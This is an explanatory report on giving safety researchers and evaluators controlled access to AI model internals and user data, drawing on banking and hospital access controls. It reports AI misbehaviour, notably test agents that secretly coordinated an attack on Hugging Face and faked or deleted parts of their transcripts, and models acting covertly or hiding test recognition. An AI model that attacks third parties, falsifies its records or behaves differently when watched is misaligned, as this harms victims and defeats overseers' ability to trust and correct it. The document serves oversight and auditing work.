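# Giving safety researchers controlled access to AI model internals and user data

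## What is being opened, to whom, and what can go wrong

Controlled access means letting selected people examine material that an organisation keeps from everyone else, under rules on who may see what, for how long, and how their access is recorded. Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, show the public little beyond the models' answers. The material they keep private includes the models themselves, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, logs of what automated agents did, and users' conversations.

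Checking a model's safety takes more than talking to it, because a model can behave well in conversation and still be able to help with a cyberattack. When an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, running commands and using other software) does damage, investigators need its records to work out how. Anthropic (2026) explained in *An update on independent evaluators* that it does not publish everything for anyone to check because some safety information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, the company lets outside specialists examine the information and has them share their evidence and conclusions.

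In July 2026 OpenAI needed this kind of help itself. It was testing whether AI agents can break into software. Roughly 1,200 agents that it meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI did not know its agents were doing this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Afterwards it brought in two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another safety group. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, working from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning.

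### Model internals and user data

The most valuable model internals are the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Internals also include the training code and data, and activations, the values a model computes while producing an answer. Unreleased checkpoints are internals too. These are versions saved partway through training, or versions that the company has not trained to refuse harmful requests.

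User data is what people and firms provide or generate when they use a deployed model. It includes symptoms someone described to a chatbot, a contract a law firm uploaded, and the list of commands an agent ran on a customer's server. It also includes the account details that link each of these to a name.

Theft is the main worry with weights because the company cannot recall a stolen copy. A closed model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and a stolen one would pose much the same risks as an openly released model, potentially with none of the mitigations. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that many safeguards are in the weights themselves, so a thief could remove them and redistribute the unconstrained model at scale. As of December 2025, no thefts of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented,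 but this is only mildly reassuring because a company might not know its weights had been stolen and would have reasons to keep quiet if it did.

The harm from an exposed conversation, by contrast, falls on a person who never agreed to the inspection. It can be complete once one acquaintance has read a single page, even if no data leaves the building. Even well-meant research carries this risk. For example, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration noted in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that a researcher may need loan applicants' personal data to test whether an AI system makes discriminatory recommendations about loans.

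Model weights and user conversations therefore need different protection. The aim with weights is to let people work on the model without copying the file elsewhere. With conversations, it is to have as few people as possible read as few of them as possible, preferably with names removed. A locked environment that blocks copying doesn't stop a curious employee from reading a user's messages inside it.

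Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, are both model internals and user data. A trace from a customer's session may repeat what the customer wrote. Traces also have commercial value to the company that built the model. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI let the July investigators publish only thirty raw snippets of its agents' reasoning, and they had to paraphrase others.

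### Who asks to look

Incident responders, the employees who must find out what a deployed system did and stop it while the harm may still be going on, need access fastest. They need agent activity records, reasoning traces and the details of any affected account within minutes or hours. They rarely need a copy of the weights. In the Hugging Face case, the first message on the agents' main message board dates from the evening of Wednesday 8 July. By Saturday afternoon about 700 agents had joined the attack, and it wound down after many of their runs ended on Sunday. If a responder had asked on Wednesday night for permission to read the transcripts and waited three working days, they could not have read them until Monday.

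Safety researchers employed by the company can usually plan ahead, so waiting a few days for access does little harm to their work. They study why a model behaves as it does, which may mean recording its activations, comparing checkpoints or retraining a copy to see whether a dangerous ability appears. Some also need samples of real conversations to learn what misuse looks like in practice. But their projects run for months, and they accumulate permissions over that time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) notes that building a large model takes so many teams that many people end up with access to the weights.

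Embedded evaluators belong to an outside organisation but work inside the company with some or all of an employee's access. The arrangement is new. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access, and OpenAI named four such groups the next month in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to look at training, evaluations and how OpenAI uses its models internally (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Embedded evaluators need broad access from the first day, because if they have to request each document, they learn only about the ones they already knew to ask for. They need even more access to investigate an incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR considers it necessary to run every model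 involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar episodes.

Auditors and academics outside the company tend to ask a narrower question, and that question determines how much access they need. Someone checking for unlawful discrimination may need only inputs and outputs, which researchers call black-box access. Someone asking what a thief could do with stolen weights needs far more; one respondent to the NTIA's consultation argued that auditors should have the resources to simulate a thief's position. That points towards white-box access, which covers all of the internals, rather than grey-box access, which covers some of them. Outsiders can often wait weeks for permission, but they also need weeks to do the work, and a release date may leave them less time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business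 days as appropriate for most model evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week.

### Terms for granting access

*Privileged access* is security engineers' term for permission to see or change what ordinary staff accounts cannot. Most of the rules for it follow from the principle of least privilege, which means that access goes only to people who need it, only to the part they need, and only for as long as they need it. The Google DeepMind researchers treat this as the first line of defence for model weights. They describe a dedicated team that monitors who can reach which part of the infrastructure and looks for access to remove.

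Standing access is privileged access that a person holds whether or not a task requires it. It is convenient and saves minutes in an emergency. It also means that a stolen password works at any time and that an employee can browse without a work reason.

Time-limited access covers one task and then expires automatically, so nobody has to remember to revoke it. Charnock and colleagues point to other industries that give auditors temporary accounts of this kind. The drawbacks are that each task needs approval first, and that an experiment sometimes stops halfway because the permission ran out.

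Break-glass access is an emergency override that lets a user past the normal restrictions at once, in exchange for a stated reason, an alert and a later review. Hospitals use the term a little more broadly. The American Medical Association's *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?* describes a step that anyone outside a patient's care team must take before opening a specially protected chart. The user authenticates again and documents a specific reason, and security or compliance staff track the access. Both kinds of override depend on someone checking afterwards, because neither keeps a determined person out.

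### Four ways to fail

Leakage means that material leaves the place where it belongs, whether or not anyone intends it. METR (2026) describes two near-misses of its own. In March 2026, an attacker found a researcher's web application whose login check had silently failed, and prompted an agent into revealing its API key, the credential that lets a program use a model. The attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks, but the key gave access only to public models. The second case came closer to exposing the material that companies worry about. In May, METR accidentally left output from sensitive models in a database that outsiders could have reached through a bug. An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it. Attackers were probing METR's systems at the time, but METR found no sign that they had discovered it.

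Leaks also happen in conversation, or by deduction. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) excerpts staff guidance that warns about calendar entries visible on meeting-room displays. The guidance also warns against confirming that METR does *not* have access to some model, since a few such denials identify the model it does have. Technical access can also allow deductions. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word may be able to work out details of its size and architecture.

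Insider misuse occurs when an authorised person uses their access for an improper purpose. It overlaps with leakage when an employee steals a file, but an employee who reads a former partner's conversations has also misused access, even if the conversations never leave the company. An evaluator could misuse access by using a version of a model without refusals to help with a real cyberattack. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists grievance, ideology, and espionage or sabotage for a foreign state among the more serious motives, and adds that even leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against the most sophisticated insiders. Insiders are hard to stop because they start with valid credentials and know the systems. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes US criminal charges against a Google employee accused of taking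 AI trade secrets to start a company in China, and a lawsuit by Yahoo against an engineer over hundreds of thousands of pages of source code. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted the Google employee, Linwei Ding, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Both cases concern trade secrets and code, and there is much less public evidence about AI company staff prying into users' conversations.

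A false or missing record undermines whatever the company does next. Reviewers use the access log, which lists who opened what, when and for what stated reason, to find misuse, and honest employees use it to answer accusations. AI agents add a second record that can be false or incomplete, their own transcripts. In the July incident, agents extensively researched how to edit, fake or delete their transcripts because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had solved their tasks. Some found a way to run one command while the transcript showed another. METR found faked passages, all small in scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and a small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from its data. There was so much material that the investigators delegated much of the reading to other AI agents, which they called often unreliable. An incident responder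 therefore cannot assume that a transcript is accurate, even when every human involved has been honest.

The opposite failure is access so narrow or slow that researchers miss a danger. The July investigators were originally supposed to have two days. OpenAI then invited them back twice, first to clear up questions about how it had assembled the data and later to supply a fuller set of transcripts. They learned only on the third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was a name, usually that of an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to others. With only the original two days, they would have mistaken one of the main organisers for a project stage.

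Apollo Research concludes more broadly in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests on the finished model, shortly before release, could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do embedded evaluation. It still seems right about this case, since the attack grew out of a test that OpenAI was running internally, and one of the models involved was internal.

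Measures against the first three failures tend to make the fourth more likely. When METR learned in May that hackers were targeting it, it shut off its staff's access to sensitive data until it understood the attack. This was a sensible way to prevent a leak, but meanwhile nobody could use the data to look for dangerous behaviour.

### Why hospitals and banks

Hospitals and banks have faced this conflict for decades. A doctor treating an unconscious stranger needs the medical record immediately, and a bank engineer fixing a failed payment system needs powerful permissions the same night, so neither institution can lock everything away. Staff at both have also abused the access their work requires, by looking up people they know or tampering with accounts. Many hospital employees are patients where they work, and their colleagues could open their charts, so some hospitals put an extra barrier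 in front of all employees' records. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, does not require that barrier, but it does require reasonable steps to ensure that people see patient information only when they need it to provide care or services.

Banking also offers a precedent for the embedded evaluator. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York places a team inside every major bank in the city, and a respondent to the NTIA's consultation proposed the arrangement as a model for AI.

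The hospital comparison fits user data better than it fits model internals. A chatbot conversation about an illness is a sensitive record about an identifiable person, much like a medical chart, and is vulnerable to the same kinds of snooping. Hospitals hold nothing closely comparable to model weights. A nurse who misuses an emergency override exposes one or several patients, whereas someone who copies the weights once has the entire model.

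## Deciding how much access a question needs

Anyone who wants access should first write down the question they are trying to answer. "Is this model safe?" is too vague, because almost any log, document or checkpoint in the company could be relevant. "Did this agent connect to computers outside the company between 8 and 13 July?" points to a particular set of records and makes it clear when the work is finished. Whoever grants the access can then look for the least revealing material that would answer the question.

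*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends that auditors also settle on their measurements and success criteria before they see any results, so that they don't fit their conclusions to what they find. With controlled access, this also means a reviewer can later check the access log against what the person said they needed.

The amount of access needed also depends on how far the investigator trusts the company. An auditor who accepts the company's records as complete needs less access than one who has to make sure the company withheld none. Whoever grants the access has to judge separately which option is least revealing for model internals and for user data.

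### Three levels of access

The European Union's code of practice asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. They consider separately what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how much time they have.

A helpful-only model is one without refusal training. Classifiers are separate filters that check prompts and answers for dangerous content. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. Log-probabilities show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. Gradients show how small changes to the model's internal numbers would alter its output.

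| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the company tells them | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Send prompts; read answers and raw reasoning traces; try checkpoints and helpful-only versions; switch classifiers off | Standing instructions to the model, topics in the training data, list and performance of safeguards | Minor updates, or models that pose little risk |
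| AL2 (grey-box) | Also fine-tune it, change how it picks words, see log-probabilities and classifier responses | Also how the company ran its own tests | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 (white-box) | Also see and change activations, see gradients, fine-tune towards any objective, inspect classifiers directly | Also the make-up of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds | When the release decision depends on the result |

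Evaluators get at least the code's 20 business days at the first two levels, and longer at the third. Charnock and colleagues think companies can clearly provide AL2 today. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

The levels are useful shorthand, but they rank how deeply someone can see into the model, not how much harm they could do. AL1 already includes the helpful-only model, which is the version a criminal would most like to have. The levels are also not defined consistently. A report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, uses the same three levels but places raw reasoning traces in AL2. A request should therefore name the material it needs as well as the level. None of the three levels includes users' conversations, so they don't help in deciding how much access to user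 data a question needs.

### Why outputs alone are often too little

Outside audits of the leading closed models once relied mostly on black-box access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that this was too weak. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of a model's possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones will expose a problem. They can easily miss a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave when it receives a hidden trigger, unless they happen to try that trigger.

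Black-box testers cannot examine a system's components separately. If a chatbot declines to explain how to make a poison, they don't know whether the model refused or a filter blocked the answer. And a company that knows the test questions can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

With white-box access, auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, and can fine-tune it to find out whether it has a hidden dangerous ability. Casper and colleagues also want "outside-the-box" access to code, documentation, training data and the company's own test results. This can sometimes replace access to the model. If the question is whether a company trained on a particular dataset, the training records are better evidence than the weights.

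Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. They ask in which contexts auditors need more, since stronger access carries more risk. They also point out that black-box results reflect how the system behaves in practice.

That last advantage has weakened, because some models now recognise tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model that a black-box tester could not have run. Researchers edited the model's reasoning traces and found that it acted covertly more often when the traces did not include speculation about being tested. Removing such speculation raised the rate of covert action from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting it lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

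Reading the traces doesn't solve this either, since a model may recognise a test without writing that down. In its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic found written signs of test recognition at a rate of 0.8%. It found unwritten signs at a rate of 6.5% using probes, which are small programs trained to detect something in a model's activations. Apollo Research therefore asks for access to activations by default wherever an evaluator can reasonably suspect that a model recognises tests or underperforms on purpose. It also asks for raw traces, fine-tuning and versions with fewer safeguards. If a company can adjust a model internally so that it mistakes a test for real use, Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same tool.

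This argument is strong for questions about how a model would behave when it thinks nobody is checking. It matters much less for questions about what a model has already done, because records of real use don't depend on a test. The o3 experiment also needed only the ability to edit reasoning traces, which is far less access than having the weights.

### Whether data can replace access

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much auditors gain from deeper access and tested whether more queries or more computing power can make up for its absence.

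They began with audit tasks for which they already knew the right answer, ψ. They then trained a small neural network, h, to play the auditor. It receives S, everything the auditor is allowed to see, and produces an estimate, h(S), that should be close to ψ. The researchers varied three resources:

- access, from the model's final answer alone, through its raw scores, to its hidden layers (the successive stages of calculation between input and output);
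- data, the number of queries or transcripts;
- compute, the number of parameters in the auditing network.

Researchers trained the auditing network with every combination of resources, r, and recorded the best score they could reach, P(r). Connecting combinations with equal scores gives a level curve, like a contour line on a map. If a curve passes through both "much access, little data" and "little access, much data", the auditor can trade one resource for the other. If a curve runs parallel to the access axis, more access doesn't improve the audit.

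In the fairness task, the auditor had to estimate how far a model's average predictions for two groups differ:

Δ = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

Across 1,650 small models, deeper access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditing network was fairly large. The small gain from deeper access makes sense because Δ is calculated from outputs, so they already contain what the auditor needs.

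The second task was to catch a developer who secretly returns the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored this with AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor who saw only the final prediction scored about 0.5 no matter how much data they had. Seeing the raw score raised AUROC by 0.08 on average, seeing the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and seeing the layer nearest the input added another 0.05.

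The third task, detecting lies, used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the auditor's score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The auditor scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and that layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that layer. A company unwilling to give full access could therefore offer only that layer and lose little of the benefit, except with Mistral's model, where deeper layers kept helping.

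The lie detectors' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie they had not seen in training, and on one kind, the detectors for two of the models were close to guessing. Deeper access sometimes made this worse, possibly because the detectors had learned details specific to the lies they trained on. Even an auditor with full access can therefore end up with a detector that misses an important lie.

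The results are a good reason to doubt that one level of access suits every audit, but the numbers shouldn't be used as thresholds. The models in the first two tasks were tiny, with five inputs each, and the lies came from a benchmark. A better auditing method might also do more with the same resources.

Charnock and colleagues write that different aspects of access do not appear to be substitutable. Their example is a backdoor, which is very hard to find from outside even with the full training dataset. More queries can still replace access to internals, but only when the model's ordinary outputs contain the answer, as they do for a fairness gap but not for a backdoor.

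### What each kind of access puts at risk

If two kinds of material would answer the question, the choice depends on what could go wrong with each. The most detailed comparison is in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a RUSI report by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026). The report draws on three online workshops, held between October and December 2025, and on 39 experts in all, including people from AI companies, evaluation groups and governments. Google supported the project.

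The result is a matrix of access types against risks. A "high" rating means that the access is a primary mechanism for the threat, and that an attack would be significantly harder without it. "Medium" means that it meaningfully helps, and "low" that its contribution is indirect or limited. The authors count six types of access in their summary and seven in the chapter on the matrix, but the matrix itself has eight rows:

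| Type of access | Risks with a "high" rating |
|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading outputs | Bypassing safeguards |
| Reading internals | Theft of the model; accidental exposure |
| Changing internals | Tampering with the model; bypassing safeguards; use for real-world harm; access that outlives its purpose |
| Configuration, such as standing instructions | None |
| Training data | Reconstructing how the company built the model; accidental exposure |
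| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Connected tools and systems | Access that outlives its purpose |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials; access that outlives its purpose |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that the riskiest type of access is write access, which lets someone change a model's internals. Someone with this access can remove the model's safeguards or plant a backdoor, and the change affects everyone who then uses that model. The danger is smaller if a researcher changes a separate copy that the company later deletes. Fine-tuning experiments can usually work this way.

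The paper also finds that stolen credentials and access that outlives its purpose worsen every other risk. An account for sending prompts may look harmless, but a thief can extract more information with it if it still works a year later. This is persuasive, but some cells of the matrix contradict it. They list lingering access as "not applicable" for people who can read internals, and it is hard to see why a forgotten account that can read weights would be safe. A company should give every account an end date, including those that can read internals.

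The ratings are expert judgement. No one has counted how often each kind of access led to each kind of harm, and the paper calls the ratings indicative and open to reclassification. It also considers only independent researchers and evaluation companies, so it gives weak support for applying the matrix to a company's own incident responders. The matrix has no column for the harm of refusing access, so a company that relied on it alone would always have a reason to refuse.

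The matrix also has no row for users' conversations. The experts assessed risks to the model and the company's secrets, and a researcher who reads ten thousand customers' chats may threaten neither. A company that used the matrix as its only guide would miss the risk to users' privacy.

### Three questions and the access they need

Three questions that a company might plausibly face show how the choice works.

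**Does the model hide its reasoning?** Researchers may want to know whether the model recognises tests without mentioning it in its reasoning trace. They need the raw traces, but these can't settle the question, because it is about what the traces leave out. The researchers also need to read activations while the model works through prompts they wrote themselves. They could begin with the layer nearest the output, where Goyal and colleagues found most of the benefit, and ask for more if the results are unclear. They don't need to change the deployed model, copy its weights or see any customer's messages. Finding hidden reasoning with probes would be informative, but finding none would leave the question open, because such detectors did badly on unfamiliar lies.

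To determine whether a deployed agent attacked a third party, an incident responder needs the agent's commands and network connections, limited to the affected account and the hours in question. The victim's logs are just as valuable. The model's internals are nearly useless here because they show what the model might do rather than what it did. METR reports that agents in the July incident tried to tamper with logs, so at least one set of records should come from a system that the agent could not write to. If the agent's records and the victim's logs show the same intrusion, the responder can answer the question without reading the rest of the customer's conversation.

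Finding out why the agent did it would require far more access. According to The Decoder, METR's questions for a full investigation include whether the agent actively deceived people and whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Answering those requires reasoning traces and training records, and METR acknowledges that the work could last weeks or months. A narrower first investigation can establish the basic facts sooner, so it makes sense to treat whether it happened and why it happened as separate requests.

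**Does a filter work as claimed?** Suppose the company claims its filter blocks 95% of a known set of requests for help with cyberattacks. Testers need to send those requests, see whether the filter blocks each one, and switch the filter off to check which requests the model would have refused anyway. This requires AL1 access plus one item from AL2, the classifier responses. Testers don't need weights, activations or reasoning traces. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have already given British and American government testers more than this, including several versions of their filters and details of how the filters work.

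However, evaluators don't always get access to a model with its restrictions turned off. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties*, an online essay from mid-2026, wrote that Apollo Research could not use Anthropic's Fable model without the classifiers that restrict AI research work. According to the same discussion, METR has said publicly that OpenAI gave it GPT-5.6 Sol without such restrictions for a pre-release test.

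A small change in the claim can completely change the access needed to test it. If the company says that its filter rarely blocks innocent users, invented attacks can't test that, and someone has to run the filter on real conversations. The tester may not have to read them, because company staff could run the filter and pass on the totals, with a person checking only a small sample of the blocked messages.

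### When investigators don't know what they need

One objection to tying access to a question is that people investigating something unfamiliar can't know in advance what will matter, as the July investigators found with "PHASEONE". A narrow question can also protect the company. Goyal and colleagues note that the July investigation had to stay within seven questions agreed beforehand, and that the investigators could not query the main model involved. Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow scope can let a company formally meet its commitments while leaving critical risks unexamined.

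They want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as the work proceeds, under an agreement that sets out in advance when access may expand, shrink or end. They don't conclude that auditors should see everything from the start. In practice, an investigator who finds something unexpected would write down what they found, the new question it raises and the extra material they need. The company would then grant the request or record its reasons for refusing. The original question would stay on file, so a reader of the final report could tell which findings came from that question and which the investigators came across along the way.

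This only works if companies answer requests quickly. If each extension takes two weeks, an investigator with a month can get only two and will stop asking. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose rapid escalation and independent mediation when the two sides disagree. They also think auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. This gives the company a reason to cooperate, because such a refusal would count against it in the auditors' conclusions.

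Recorded steps still don't help with material the investigator has never heard of. A company could reduce this problem by giving investigators a catalogue of its records, so that they know what they could request. Brundage and colleagues suggest randomly sampling logs for the most demanding audits, which can turn up things that neither side thought to mention. The case for giving a few outsiders employee-level access is much stronger for searches with no specific question behind them, such as looking for dangerous behaviour that nobody has noticed yet.

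## Approving planned access: how banks handle powerful accounts

Once a researcher knows what they need to see, someone else has to decide whether to allow it. Banks have the most developed procedures for approving access that can wait a day or two, because their engineers regularly need accounts that could move money or erase evidence of a transfer.

American bank examiners use a handbook from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a joint body of the agencies that supervise US banks. FFIEC (2016) treats access as privileged when it lets someone override a system's controls. For example, a payments clerk can enter a transfer, but the system will block it if it exceeds the clerk's limit. An administrator of the same system may be able to raise that limit or delete the record of the transfer.

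### One engineer, one evening

Suppose a batch of salary payments has failed and a database engineer has to correct forty entries tonight. In a bank with a well-run procedure, the work goes roughly like this:

1. The engineer files a request tied to a ticket, the numbered record of the fault. The request names the database, the intended change and the time needed.
2. Someone who gains nothing from the request approves it, usually the person responsible for the database. The engineer's manager can confirm that the job is real, but the manager also wants the salaries paid tonight, so their word isn't enough.
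3. A vault, which is a locked store of passwords, issues the credential. Many vaults log the engineer in directly, so that the engineer never sees the password.
4. The system records the session, including the commands and sometimes the screen.
5. Access ends automatically at a set time, even if the engineer forgets to log out.
6. The vault changes the password, so any copy the engineer made no longer works.

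If the ticket mentions forty salary entries and the recording shows a search for a celebrity's account, the engineer has some explaining to do.

The FFIEC also recommends that engineers use a separate account for privileged work. That way, if an engineer opens an infected email attachment in their everyday account, the attacker doesn't gain administrator access.

Some banks keep temporary "firefighter" accounts for unusual repairs. The name is common among users of SAP, a business software package. A firefighter account has broad powers that an engineer's own account lacks. The bank decides in advance who may use it, the engineer gives a reason when opening it, and a named controller reads the log afterwards. Several people may use the same account at different times, so the bank must record who had it when. Otherwise the bank would be going against FFIEC's advice on shared privileged accounts.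 Firefighter accounts resemble the emergency overrides in hospitals, but a bank can also use them for planned work and require approval first.

### What the rules require

Financial rules on powerful accounts differ in legal force. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) binds banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU, and Article 21 of the technical standards adopted under it covers access. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Technology Risk Management Guidelines* (2021) are advice from a regulator. PCI DSS, the security standard for payment cards, applies to companies through their contracts with banks and card networks. Its current text, which the website WithPCI reproduces, requires documented approval by authorised staff.

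| Rules | Who approves access | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| EU standards under DORA | People to whom the firm has assigned that responsibility | As long as the task requires; the firm updates access rights at least every six months for critical systems and every year for others |
| FFIEC handbook | Typically the employee's manager and the owner of the data or application | As long as the task requires, or one event at a time |
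| Singapore guidelines | Appropriate parties, such as the owner of the system or data | As long as the task requires |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | Authorised personnel | As long as the job function requires |

The six steps above go further than these texts. PCI DSS, for example, requires password changes only where the password is the sole proof of identity, and then at least every 90 days, according to Open Security Architecture's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard v4.0.1*. A vault that changes the password after each session is much stricter. The EU standards come closest to the full procedure because they call for dedicated administrator accounts where possible and automated management of privileged access where feasible.

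The rules don't include measurements of how much fraud they prevent. There is some evidence that unchecked changes cause other problems. Singapore's regulator has found that poor management of system changes was an underlying cause of a significant number of IT incidents at financial firms. In June 2026 it proposed a binding requirement for controls against unauthorised changes, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed amendments to notices on technology risk management* (2026).

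### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means designing jobs so that one person cannot complete a sensitive task alone. An employee who can both add and pay suppliers can invent a company and send it money. The EU standards tell firms to look at combinations of access rights, because two permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. FFIEC also recommends dividing administrators' work so that none of them can hide their own activity or control an entire system.

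The Monetary Authority of Singapore has a stronger version of two-person approval that it calls "never alone", in which two people carry out a critical task together or one performs it and the other checks it. Its examples of sensitive functions include generating PINs, creating cryptographic keys and using administrative accounts. Under its guidelines, nobody has a right to confidential data merely because of their rank, so a chief executive would need approval too.

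The British bank Barings, which collapsed in February 1995 with losses of £827 million, is the standard example of what happens without separation of duties. Nick Leeson ran both the trading desk and the settlement office, which confirms and records trades, at the bank's futures business in Singapore. He hid losing trades in an account numbered 88888. Internal auditors had warned the year before the collapse that he held both roles, but the bank had not separated them.

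Roger Duronio, a systems administrator at the brokerage UBS PaineWebber, was unhappy with his bonus and used his access to plant destructive code on the company's network. He then resigned and bet that the parent company's share price would fall. On 4 March 2002 the code began deleting files on more than 1,000 computers. Repairs cost more than $3 million, and a US court later sentenced him to 97 months in prison. Closing his account when he left couldn't stop the code, which was already in place. The company lacked an effective check on what an administrator installed.

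Requiring two people to act together doesn't always prevent fraud. In February 2018 Punjab National Bank, a large state-owned Indian bank, disclosed about $1.8 billion of fraudulent transactions at a single branch in Mumbai. It accused two employees of sending guarantees to other banks over SWIFT, the international network for payment messages, without entering them in the bank's books. The bank had not linked its SWIFT terminal to its main ledger, so nobody outside the branch had a record to compare with the messages.

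These cases show how controls fail, but we can't use them to estimate how often controls succeed, because frauds that a second approver stops rarely make the news.

### The Binance theft

Outsiders can also exploit privileged access by taking over the computer of someone who has it. On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. They had spent five months getting into employees' computers, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026).

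In June an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but by then the attackers knew what his job was and who he worked with. In September they held fake job interviews with another engineer and persuaded him to download a malicious coding test onto his work computer. On 20 October they used that computer and an internal AI tool to take over the machines of two members of the wallet team, including the engineer whose previous computer they had infected in June.

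On his new machine they found a token, a digital credential that let its holder deploy containers (packages of running code) into Binance's systems. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) gives Binance's account of what followed. On 29 October the attackers logged on to the other wallet engineer's computer, used the stolen credentials to deploy a container, and ran a malicious script. Between 20:05 and 20:09 they took 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets, and then took other currencies. By 3 November Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion.

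The attackers apparently never stole the wallets' private keys, the secret numbers that authorise payments, and Binance's *Security Incident Update* reported no evidence of a key leak. They didn't need the keys, because the container let them submit withdrawals that Binance's own systems then signed. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) explains that exchanges let internet-connected wallets pay out without a human approving each withdrawal because customers want their money quickly. Having a person approve millions of withdrawals would be impractical. Exchanges deploy new code next to the signing system much less often, and requiring a second person to approve those deployments could have helped.

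A vault would also have helped, but only partly. The attackers would have found no token on the laptop when they arrived, but they had nine days and could have waited for the engineer to take out a credential for legitimate work. It isn't clear whether Binance required a second person to approve deployments. If another wallet engineer could have approved one with a click on a work computer, the attackers might have supplied that approval too, since they controlled two of the team's machines. An approver therefore needs to confirm with something the attackers can't operate remotely, such as a physical security key that the approver has to touch.

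### How much a second approver adds

Whether two approvers are much better than one depends on how independently they judge. Suppose the first approver wrongly accepts 2% of improper requests. The chance that an improper request gets past both is:

P(both approve) = P(first approves) × P(second approves, given that the first approved)

If the second approver also makes mistakes 2% of the time, and makes them independently, this comes to 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%. If the second approver instead accepts 95% of whatever the first has accepted, it comes to 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019, or 1.9%. For 10,000 improper requests, the difference looks like this:

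| Arrangement | Improper requests that get through |
|---|---|
| One approver | 200 |
| Two independent approvers | 4 |
| Two approvers, the second usually following the first | 190 |

A third approver who also follows the others 95% of the time would only reduce the number to about 180. A single approver who took more care and made half as many mistakes would let through 100, far fewer than three approvers who mostly copy one another.

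The percentages are invented, but the situations that lead approvers to the same decision are familiar. If two approvers share a manager who wants the project finished by Friday, both have the same reason to say yes. The second may also see the first signature and assume someone has already checked the details. And if the requester gives both the same misleading explanation, they may make the same mistake without speaking to each other.

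To address these causes, the two approvers should report to different managers, and neither should have a stake in the deadline. The second should decide before seeing the first's decision. The requester shouldn't choose the approvers, because people learn which colleague never asks questions. The company could instead pick the second approver at random from a qualified group. It could also estimate its own version of the 95% figure by occasionally submitting improper test requests and counting how often the second approver approves the ones the first approved.

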